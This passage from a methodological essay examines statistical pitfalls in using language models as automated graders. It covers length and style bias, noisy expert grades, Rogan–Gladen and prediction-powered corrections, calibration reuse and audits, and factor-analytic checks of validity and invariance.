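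The same reasoning applies to style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five automated judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate, so it may have preferred formatted answers because they are easier to read. The reported margin of error for the human figure, about ±13 points, treats all 60 choices as independent. If the two people agreed on every pair, the margin would be nearer ±18 points, which would put the smallest of the four differences in doubt.

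Adding length to the regression can also mislead an evaluator who only wants to know which system is better. Suppose that, in a larger version of the two-scaffold comparison, B's answers average 200 words more than A's, and the judge gives one undeserved point for every extra 100 words. The regression becomes

$$\text{gap}=1+0\times B+0.01\times\text{extra words}$$

B receives two undeserved points on average even though the scaffold's coefficient is zero, so the zero coefficient does not show that the comparison is fair. To decide whether the automated ranking is right, the evaluator needs the total difference in gap, estimated without length in the model. Including length helps to explain that difference.

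### How noisy expert grades can imitate a bias

Some regressions can also show a length bias in an automated grader that has none. Suppose the grader measures quality perfectly, an expert's grade is quality plus random error, and longer answers tend to be better. An evaluator regresses the automated score on the expert grade and length, expecting the expert grade to control for quality. Because the expert grade is noisy, it controls for quality only partly, and the coefficient on length reflects some of the remaining differences in quality.

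With quality and length both in standard deviations, a correlation of $r$ between them, and an expert reliability of $\rho$, the coefficient on length is

$$\frac{r(1-\rho)}{1-\rho r^2}$$

It is zero only if the expert grades are perfectly reliable or length is unrelated to quality. If $r$ is 0.4 and one expert has a reliability of 0.5, the apparent bias falls as experts are added:

| Experts per output | Reliability of their average | Apparent length bias of a perfect grader |
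|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

More outputs would not reduce these figures. They would only make the false bias more statistically significant.

The same problem affects estimates of self-preference. The annotators in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues had an average alpha of 0.28. If we treat that as a rough reliability, the average of three annotators' grades has a reliability of about 0.54, so the human grade may leave nearly half the variation in quality unexplained. A fair judge would then seem to favour itself if it writes better answers than the other models, and to mark itself down if it writes worse ones.

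That closely matches some of the results, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the strongest models and Llama 3 8B was among the weaker ones. But it can't easily explain the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Alpha may also understate the annotators' reliability, because most answers received high grades and all three annotators gave the same grade 81% of the time. Some of the self-preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

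Using the gap as the outcome avoids this problem if the grader uses the scale as experts do. The perfect grader's gap is then the expert's error with its sign reversed, which is unrelated to length. But if a grader's scores vary only half as much as quality does, its gap falls by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation that quality rises. Longer answers are better on average, so the grader appears biased against length, by 0.2 in the example above. An evaluator should run both regressions and be suspicious of a length effect that appears in only one.

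When several experts grade each output, researchers can also check whether judges avoid extreme scores. Sunkavalli found that judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human score, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Avoiding extreme scores could produce this pattern. But some essays land in the weakest group because a person marked them too harshly, and a fair judge would also score those higher.

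More than one expert had graded each English essay, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one expert's score and compare the judges with a second expert, whose errors had not affected the sorting. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

### Changing only the suspected confounder

Adding experts reduces the noise but doesn't separate properties that usually occur together, such as length, detail and formatting. An evaluator can separate them by editing the outputs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to increase one feature of a response, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, about the same. The researchers collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature, so they could see when an automated preference differed from the human one.

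The method needs human grades. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) criticises an earlier test for checking only whether a judge's verdict stays the same, because that can't distinguish a biased verdict from one that was simply wrong. Edits may also change more than the evaluator intended. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example, and the judge would then be right to raise the score.

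Adding a fixed piece of harmless filler avoids that difficulty. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used this method and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax judges. But filler tests only the crudest kind of padding, since a judge could ignore an irrelevant paragraph and still overvalue a fluent answer that makes each point twice.

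For the two scaffolds, the evaluator could have an editor expand a sample of A's answers to B's typical length without adding content, then give both versions to the judge and to several experts who don't know which is which. If the judge's scores rise by two points and the experts' scores stay the same, length can account for the whole difference in gap. If the judge's scores rise by only half a point, something else about B's answers accounts for the other 1.5 points, and correcting for length would still leave B ahead by half a point.

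## The view that scores should be corrected with a small expert sample

On the third view, a biased automated grader is acceptable if the evaluator can measure its errors on a calibration sample well enough to remove them. The grader scores thousands of outputs, experts grade perhaps a hundred of them, and the evaluator uses those hundred to adjust the average of the rest. An evaluator who only needs accurate averages doesn't have to know why the grader favours one scaffold.

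This correction doesn't require the grader to match an expert on every output. It also requires less of the evaluator than a regression does, since a regression gives misleading answers if it leaves out an important cause. It produces a realistic margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge that passed 30% of wrong answers and failed 10% of right ones. Without a correction, the 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out.

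The main dispute is over where the calibration sample has to come from. If every new scaffold or model needs its own sample, the method may save much less expert time than it first appears to.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When scores are pass or fail, two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of outputs deserving a pass that the judge passes. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of outputs deserving a fail that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, meaning the rate experts would give, the judge's pass rate $p$ combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

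$$p=Se\,\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta)=(Se+Sp-1)\,\theta+(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample.

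The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, the difference between their judged pass rates is $J$ times the true difference. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, $J$ is 0.6, and a true lead of 10 points appears as 6. Applying one calibration to both systems restores the lead to 10, but it can't change which system is ahead, so it can't correct a ranking that the judge has reversed.

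### Equal pass rates, unequal scaffolds

In an invented case, a judge passes 62% of the outputs from each of two scaffolds. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 for the first scaffold but 0.6 for the second, perhaps because the second scaffold's wrong answers are more polished. The true pass rates are

$$\frac{0.62+0.8-1}{0.9+0.8-1}=0.60\qquad\qquad\frac{0.62+0.6-1}{0.9+0.6-1}=0.44$$

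If an evaluator calibrated the judge on the first scaffold and applied that calibration to both, they would report 60% for each and miss a 16-point difference.

Calibrating each scaffold separately removes this bias but can leave a very imprecise estimate. When the judge has scored so many outputs that $p$ is practically exact, the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

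where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of outputs in the calibration sample that experts passed and failed. With 100 expert grades from the second scaffold, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points. Ignoring the judge and averaging the same 100 expert grades would give about ±10.

The correction can do worse than the expert grades alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of sampled outputs that experts passed, which is itself an estimate of the true pass rate. When the true rate is 50%, a judge needs sensitivity and specificity of at least about 0.85 for the correction to beat a plain average of the expert grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with users' votes as the reference. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval,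 GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

The paper's example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 10 points, is a special case because the judged pass rate of 30% equals the judge's rate of mistaken passes. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval has no room below it. At a judged rate of 50% with the same judge, an interval that short would require nearly 900 labels by the variance formula. The paper's intervals for six models on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points long, although they contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

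Small calibration samples can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of agent conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge finds no defects, the correction formula returns zero or less whatever the judge's error rates are.

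### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert grades more efficiently. The evaluator takes the average automated score over all $N$ outputs and adds the average difference between expert and automated scores over the $n$ paired ones:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-a_j)$$

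The second term is the mean gap with its sign reversed. For the second scaffold in the invented case, the judged pass rate is 62% and the mean gap is 18 points, so the corrected pass rate is 44%. The method works on any numerical scale, whereas extending Rogan–Gladen to a six-point scale requires estimating 30 separate error rates.

If the paired outputs are a random sample and the two averages come from separate outputs, the variance is

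$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{e-a}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the automated scores and $\sigma_{e-a}^2$ is the variance of the difference between expert and automated scores. The first part shrinks towards zero as the grader scores more outputs. The second depends on how much the gap varies from output to output, not on its average size. A grader that is always exactly three points too generous adds no error at all.

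With a poor grader, however, the gap can vary more than the expert grades themselves do, and the evaluator would be better off without the automated scores. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the automated scores a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar e+\lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{all}}-\bar a_{\text{paired}})$$

Suppose the grader scored the paired outputs higher than the rest. They were probably better than average, so the expert average $\bar e$ is probably too high, and the formula lowers it. A weight of 0 gives the plain expert average, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With unlimited automated scores and a correlation of $r$ between the two sets of scores, the variance is

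$$\frac{\sigma_e^2-2\lambda r\sigma_e\sigma_a+\lambda^2\sigma_a^2}{n}$$

This variance is smallest when $\lambda=r\sigma_e/\sigma_a$, where it equals $\sigma_e^2(1-r^2)/n$, compared with $\sigma_e^2/n$ for an average of $n$ expert grades alone. Each expert grade combined with the automated scores therefore adds as much precision as at most $1/(1-r^2)$ expert grades used alone. For pass or fail scores, the Rogan–Gladen variance simplifies in the same way, and the corresponding figure is $r^2/(1-r^2)$.

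| Correlation between grader and expert | Value of one expert grade, tuned prediction-powered inference | Value of one expert grade, Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the untuned version has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided the calibration sample comes from the same population as the outputs under evaluation. So the disappointing result on Chatbot Arena is mostly a weakness of that formula, not of calibration samples in general. In the invented case, 100 expert grades per scaffold give these estimates and 95% margins, in percentage points:

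| Method | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 60 ± 9.6 | 44 ± 9.7 | 16 ± 13.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60 ± 9.6 | 44 ± 16.4 | 16 ± 19.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 60 ± 6.8 | 44 ± 8.4 | 16 ± 10.8 |

Rogan–Gladen alone would leave the evaluator unsure which scaffold is better.

Even the best gains are modest, and noise in the experts' grades limits them further. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one expert's grade, even a perfect automated judge correlates with that grade at only $\sqrt\rho$, so each expert grade combined with the automated scores is worth at most $1/(1-\rho)$ expert grades used alone. The experts who graded Google's geospatial agent had a reliability of roughly 0.56, which puts the limit at about 2.3.

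If evaluators oversample difficult outputs, they need to apply the same sampling weights to the expert-minus-automated term as to any other estimate of the gap. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of this method to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme. An evaluator who uses early results to decide which models to compare next needs a version designed for adaptive sampling.

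### Which calibrations survive a change of condition

Reusing an old calibration sample saves the most expert time. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage here because it reuses only the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference reuses the mean gap between the judge's scores and the expert grades, which depends on the share of outputs that should pass.

If half of a weaker system's outputs deserve to pass, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 will pass 55% of them, which is 5 points too high. If 80% of a stronger system's outputs deserve to pass, the same judge will pass 76%, which is 4 points too low. An evaluator who measured the gap on the weaker system and subtracted it from the stronger system's score would report 71% instead of 80%, although the judge had not changed. Rogan–Gladen would give 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms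 this pattern in simulations, where Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five estimators without bias when the calibration sample and the test outputs had different true pass rates.

But this protects the evaluator only if the error rates stay the same. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes, which would both raise the pass rate and lower the judge's specificity. Researchers often have to assume that the rates haven't changed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, used a judge to decide whether comments by different reviewers were similar. Its calibration sample, built around AI reviews, put the judge's sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968. The researchers then applied those rates to pairs of human reviewers, which the sample did not include. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

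### A calibration borrowed from another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when evaluators borrow a calibration. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, so the study tests the statistics of calibration, not agreement with experts. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set.

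In the shared design, Fiedler measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers and used them for both models. This imitates an evaluator who has labels for an existing model but not for a new model being compared with it. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead on biology questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
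|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was the better model, but both judges scored it lower. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. If model A borrows model B's calibration, the bias in A's corrected pass rate is

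$$\frac{\theta_A\,(Se_A-Se_B)-(1-\theta_A)(Sp_A-Sp_B)}{J_B}$$

In the invented case, where the correction for the second scaffold used error rates from the first, this is $0.56\times0.2/0.7=0.16$, which is the entire missing difference. A weaker judge makes the error larger because the formula divides by $J$. For Qwen's biology answers, Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.38, so the division more than doubled the effect of any mismatch in its error rates.

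PPI++ identified the right winner using half the calibration questions for each model, which kept the total number of labels the same as in the shared design. But it overestimated Gemma's lead by 9 or 10 points. For Gemma's answers, Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09, barely better than chance, so the estimate relied heavily on the calibration questions. Gemma may have done unusually well on those questions, and all the biology results come from a single random split.

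Some of the judges' apparent errors may also come from the task. A judge that correctly rejected flawed reasoning would count as wrong if the model had still picked the right letter. The study is therefore a poor guide to these judges' accuracy, but borrowing error rates has the same effect whatever caused the rates to differ.

Fiedler proposes checking whether $J$ is reasonably high for each model and whether the difference in $J$ between models is close to zero before trusting a corrected comparison. For biology, both checks gave clear warnings. They were less useful for mathematics, where the models were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in $J$ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats a difference near zero as necessary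 but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

The difference in $J$ can also be zero when there is a serious mismatch. If sensitivity is 0.1 lower for one model and specificity is 0.1 higher, $J$ is the same for both, but with a $J$ of 0.6 the borrowed correction is wrong by 17 points. A similar mismatch occurred on the engineering questions, where Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma than for Qwen and its sensitivity was slightly higher. The interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which takes no extra labels.

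### Learning a calibration and auditing its reuse

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reuse a calibration but check it against a few new expert labels in each setting.

The method starts with outputs from one configuration that have both a judge's score and a more trustworthy grade. It uses isotonic regression to predict the grade from the score, fitting the best curve that never falls as the score rises. A second version first combines the judge's score with the answer's length, so two answers with the same score but different lengths can receive different predictions. The evaluator then has the judge score a new configuration's outputs, uses the curve to convert each score to a predicted grade, and averages the predictions.

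In the audit, the evaluator samples perhaps 50 to 200 outputs from the new configuration and obtains trustworthy grades for them. The residual for each output is its grade minus its predicted grade. If the average residual differs significantly from zero, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps using the old curve. This tests the right quantity, because the average residual over all the configuration's outputs equals the error in its predicted average. But it can miss errors on particular kinds of output, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

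In the main experiment, five configurations answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They were a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and one designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 provided the trustworthy grades at about 16 times the price. No human experts took part, so the results show how well a cheap model can match an expensive model's grades.

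Calibration greatly improved the margins of error. The intervals around uncorrected scores never contained GPT-5's average, while the best corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Calibration improved ranking much less. Averaged over different sample sizes and numbers of labels, the uncorrected judge ordered 90.9% of pairs of configurations correctly, compared with 91.8% for the calibrated judge and 94.4% when it also used length. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, which was easy to place last, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the judge ranks configurations of similar quality.

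Three of the four new configurations passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve had been fitted to ordinary answers and scored the bad ones far too high, though not high enough to change their rank. An evaluator could subtract 0.31 from the score, but Landesberg and Narayan advise withholding it by default because the subtraction corrects only the average. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own code. The failure was smaller, with an average residual of −0.065, but it was also statistically significant.

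On preferences between pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan's method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen. Their method did worse than Rogan–Gladen when they changed the share of wins in the calibration sample to 30% or 70% while the test set stayed near 51%. Its estimates moved by 0.14 in the same direction as the sample, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007. An evaluator who has to reuse an old sample with an unusual mix of good and bad outputs may therefore be better off with Rogan–Gladen, even though it is less precise.

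### What fresh labels cost

The strongest practical objection to correction is that trustworthy comparisons need expert labels from every condition, and automated grading was supposed to avoid the expense of those labels. Dividing a fixed number of labels among many conditions soon leaves too few in each.

In Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Follow-up prompts then either neutrally asked them to reconsider or insisted that the thing existed. According to the automated scores, insistence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points. A language model served as the reference rater and labelled 300 matched responses to each prompt. Its labels showed an increase of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the automated rates,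 using 48 labels from each prompt condition, and got an increase of 3.2 points, with an interval of −14.6 to 19.7. This estimate was too imprecise to use, and Crayton concludes that the correction couldn't replace labelling the matched responses directly.

Part of that imprecision comes from choosing Rogan–Gladen, and 48 labels is a small sample for any method. Fiedler's results suggest that dividing a fixed number of labels between two models can work better than using them all on one. But dividing them among ten or twenty conditions would leave far fewer for each.

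Landesberg and Narayan reply that an audit needs far fewer labels than a full regrade. In their cost example, grading 5,000 answers from each of five configurations with GPT-5 costs $55.00. Calibrating on 250 grades and using the judge for everything else costs $4.05, about 14 times less. That excludes the audits, which would add 50 to 200 grades for each of the other four configurations and reduce the saving to a factor of 9 to 12. If human experts replaced GPT-5, the judge's price would hardly matter, and the evaluator would need 450 to 1,050 expert grades instead of 25,000.

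This comparison is too favourable to the audit, because an evaluator without a judge would ask experts to grade a random sample rather than all 25,000 answers. Suppose expert grades in a new condition have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the calibrated predictions. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

| Expert grades in the new condition | Margin, expert grades alone | Margin, average residual |
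|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.069 | ±0.042 |
| 200 | ±0.035 | ±0.021 |
| 600 | ±0.020 | ±0.012 |

An audit with 50 labels would easily catch a failure as large as −0.31. But a bias of 0.04 would pass about half the time, and it could change which of two good systems ranks higher. The rule also rewards evaluators for collecting fewer labels, since that makes them more likely to pass. An equivalence band for the average residual would fix this. For a band of ±0.02, the audit needs at least 216 labels, even when the average residual is exactly zero. Estimating the average from expert grades alone with the same margin takes 600 labels.

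At that point, the audit needs as many labels as a new correction. Adding the average residual from the same 216 labels to the predicted average, a form of prediction-powered inference, gives a margin of ±0.02 whether or not the old calibration still holds. The audit saves labels only when the evaluator can tolerate more bias than random error. For example, when one system leads by 20 points, a few dozen labels per condition can rule out a grading error of that size. For a two-point lead, the evaluator should use the new labels to correct the scores or, if there are too few, follow Fiedler's advice and make a weaker claim.

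## The view that scores must share a trait with expert grades

On the fourth view, evaluators should accept an automated score only if it measures the same quality as the expert grade, in the same way in every condition. Subtracting an automated grader's average error gives a good estimate of the average expert grade, but it doesn't show what the grader responds to. Agreement with expert grades is weak evidence that a score meets this standard, because an automated grader and an expert can agree when both reward fluent writing.

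In an invented case, quality and fluency are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. An expert's grade is 0.8 times an output's quality plus 0.6 times its fluency, while a judge scores fluency alone. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. A new scaffold then polishes every answer, so the standard deviation of fluency falls to 0.25 and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2\times0.25^2}}\approx0.18$$

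The figure for a judge that scored quality alone would have moved in the opposite direction, from 0.80 to 0.98. A calibration sample would bring the fluency judge's averages into line with the expert's, but fluency would still raise the corrected averages because it also raises the expert's grades.

*ValueBlindBench* (2026) tests judges on written investment rationales before anyone knows the returns. It warns that judges reward length, confident phrasing and text that imitates the rubric, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

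### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this problem in 1959. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates well with a different method of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it correlates less well with measures of other traits. To test both, the evaluator measures at least two traits with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

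Here the traits are qualities of an output and the methods are kinds of grader. In this invented matrix, experts and a judge each scored the same outputs for accuracy and for clarity.

| | Expert accuracy | Expert clarity | Judge accuracy | Judge clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accuracy | 1 | | | |
| Expert clarity | 0.32 | 1 | | |
| Judge accuracy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | |
| Judge clarity | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1 |

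The judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.40 for accuracy and 0.48 for clarity. Campbell and Fiske require these figures to be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits. They are higher than 0.24 and 0.20, the correlations between one grader's accuracy scores and the other's clarity scores. But they are lower than 0.64, the correlation between the judge's own accuracy and clarity scores. The judge's accuracy scores are therefore more closely related to its clarity scores than to the experts' accuracy scores. An evaluator who validated only the accuracy score would have had the 0.40 but none of the correlations to compare it with.

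A high correlation between two traits isn't always a fault, since accurate answers may really be clearer. The experts' correlation of 0.32 helps estimate how much of the judge's 0.64 comes from the outputs themselves, although random errors in the experts' grades make 0.32 too low.

### Factor analysis, step by step

Factor analysis separates these explanations by treating the scores as effects of a few unobserved variables, called factors. It starts from the correlation matrix. In the simplest model, one factor $F$ lies behind every score:

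$$x_i=\lambda_iF+\varepsilon_i$$

When the scores and the factor are measured in standard deviations, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between score $i$ and the factor. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is unrelated to the factor and to the other errors, so the correlation between scores $i$ and $j$ should equal the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

The next step is to choose the number of factors. A popular rule keeps only factors with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue measures how much of the total variance lies along one independent direction in the data, in units of one score's variance. In the invented matrix, the largest eigenvalue is 2.16 and the others are below 1, so an analyst following the rule would keep one factor and treat all four scores as measures of a single quality.

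That conclusion fails a test of fit, which compares the correlations that a model implies with the observed ones. With one factor and four scores, there are three ways to split the scores into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations. Each product should equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Here the products are

$$0.32\times0.64=0.205\qquad0.40\times0.48=0.192\qquad0.24\times0.20=0.048$$

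so one factor can't explain the matrix.

In a confirmatory model, the evaluator specifies in advance which factors affect which scores. A sensible one for this case has accuracy $A$, clarity $C$, and a method factor $M$ for whatever general impression affects both of the judge's scores:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{expert accuracy}&=e_AA+\varepsilon_1&\qquad\text{judge accuracy}&=j_AA+mM+\varepsilon_3\\ \text{expert clarity}&=e_CC+\varepsilon_2&\qquad\text{judge clarity}&=j_CC+mM+\varepsilon_4\end{aligned}$$

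Accuracy and clarity can correlate, at $\phi$, but the model assumes that $M$ is unrelated to both. The method factor then has no effect on correlations between the judge and the experts, and those correlations give $\phi$ directly:

$$\phi^2=\frac{(e_Aj_C\phi)(e_Cj_A\phi)}{(e_Aj_A)(e_Cj_C)}=\frac{0.24\times0.20}{0.40\times0.48}=0.25$$

So the two traits correlate at 0.5. The remaining equations give loadings of 0.8 for both expert grades, 0.5 for the judge's accuracy score and 0.6 for its clarity score. The traits account for $0.5\times0.6\times0.5=0.15$ of the correlation between the judge's two scores. The other 0.49 is $m^2$, so $m$ is 0.7.

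Accuracy therefore explains 25% of the variance in the judge's accuracy score, and the general impression explains 49%. The method factor is a form of halo effect. A scaffold that improved the judge's impression by one standard deviation, perhaps through length or tone, would raise the accuracy score more than an equally large improvement in accuracy.

This model has six unknowns and the matrix has six correlations, so the model fits perfectly even if it is wrong. To test it, the evaluator needs more traits or more graders.

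Real analyses involve more judgement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked language models to rate statements about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and ran a factor analysis on 240 of the statements. Parallel analysis, which keeps factors that explain more variance than factors in random data, yielded 19 factors. Contreras judged this too many, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and kept five.

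When Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, the loadings were nearly the same. But the confirmatory model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.528, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The larger problem was that the self-reports correlated at only 0.09 on average with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' actual behaviour. The self-reports were therefore not valid, even though the factors were stable and the answers were consistent.

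### Equal loadings and equal intercepts

For a comparison between conditions, the evaluator has to check that the relation between score and quality is the same in each. For output $i$ in condition $c$,

$$\text{score}_{ic}=\tau_c+\lambda_c\,q_i+\varepsilon_{ic}$$

where $q_i$ is the output's quality, $\lambda_c$ is the loading and $\tau_c$ is the intercept, the expected score at a quality of zero. If the loadings are equal, a two-point difference between two outputs from one scaffold reflects the same difference in quality as it would under the other. Psychometricians call this metric invariance. To compare averages, the evaluator also needs equal intercepts, or scalar invariance, because with equal loadings

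$$\overline{\text{score}}_B-\overline{\text{score}}_A=(\tau_B-\tau_A)+\lambda(\bar q_B-\bar q_A)$$

In the invented example where experts and the grader preferred different scaffolds, treating the expert grade as quality gives a loading of 1 under both scaffolds. But the intercepts are 1 and 3, and that difference reversed the ranking.

Checking the loadings (how much the judge's score changes per point of quality) matters when quality is likely to change, because the mean gaps can be equal under two scaffolds whose loadings differ. Suppose a judge's score equals quality $q$ under scaffold A but equals $3+0.5q$ under scaffold B, and B's outputs have an average quality of 6. The judge's average score matches average quality under both scaffolds, so comparing average scores gives the correct ranking. If a developer then improves B until its average quality is 8, the judge's average score for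 B rises only to 7. If A's average is 7.5, the judge ranks A first even though B is better.

An evaluator can't reliably find these intercepts by regressing the judge's scores on one expert's grades, because noise in the grades flattens the slope and raises the intercept. If the expert's reliability is $\rho$ in each condition, even a perfect judge appears to have a slope of $\rho$ and an intercept of $(1-\rho)\bar q_c$. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the scaffolds' average qualities are 5.2 and 4.2, the apparent intercepts are 2.6 and 2.1, which differ by half a point even though the true intercepts are equal.

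Factor models treat quality as unobserved and estimate it from several experts' grades. The evaluator fits the model to both conditions at once, keeping the experts' loadings and intercepts equal across conditions so that quality has a common scale. The evaluator then requires the judge's loading to be equal across conditions, and then its intercept as well. If either step makes the fit clearly worse, the judge is not invariant. The method assumes that the experts are invariant. If they also became more generous under the new scaffold, the test would count their generosity as higher quality.

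Changes to the judge often resemble a change of intercept. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, while accuracy rarely changed much. Even if this leniency cancels out within a study, it can distort comparisons between studies that used different judges.

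### Five criteria that move together

The best-known evidence that judges fail to separate traits comes from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena-Hard Auto. In this benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the five criteria appeared to supply little more information than one would have.

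Feuer and colleagues collected no expert grades, however, so their matrix has several traits but no expert method. It can't separate a judge's general impression from real correlations between the criteria. Those correlations may have been high, because the models in one set ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Such a weak model would lose on almost every criterion under any competent grader. When the judges rated one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the models stayed in nearly the same order. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a judge copies its first rating into the rest of the form, but the same impression could still affect each separate rating.

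A second analysis tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the criteria. The researchers predicted each verdict from the five ratings, using a regression with squared terms and interactions. The regression left 26.2% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. They interpret this unexplained variance as a sign that the judges' verdicts departed from their rubric.

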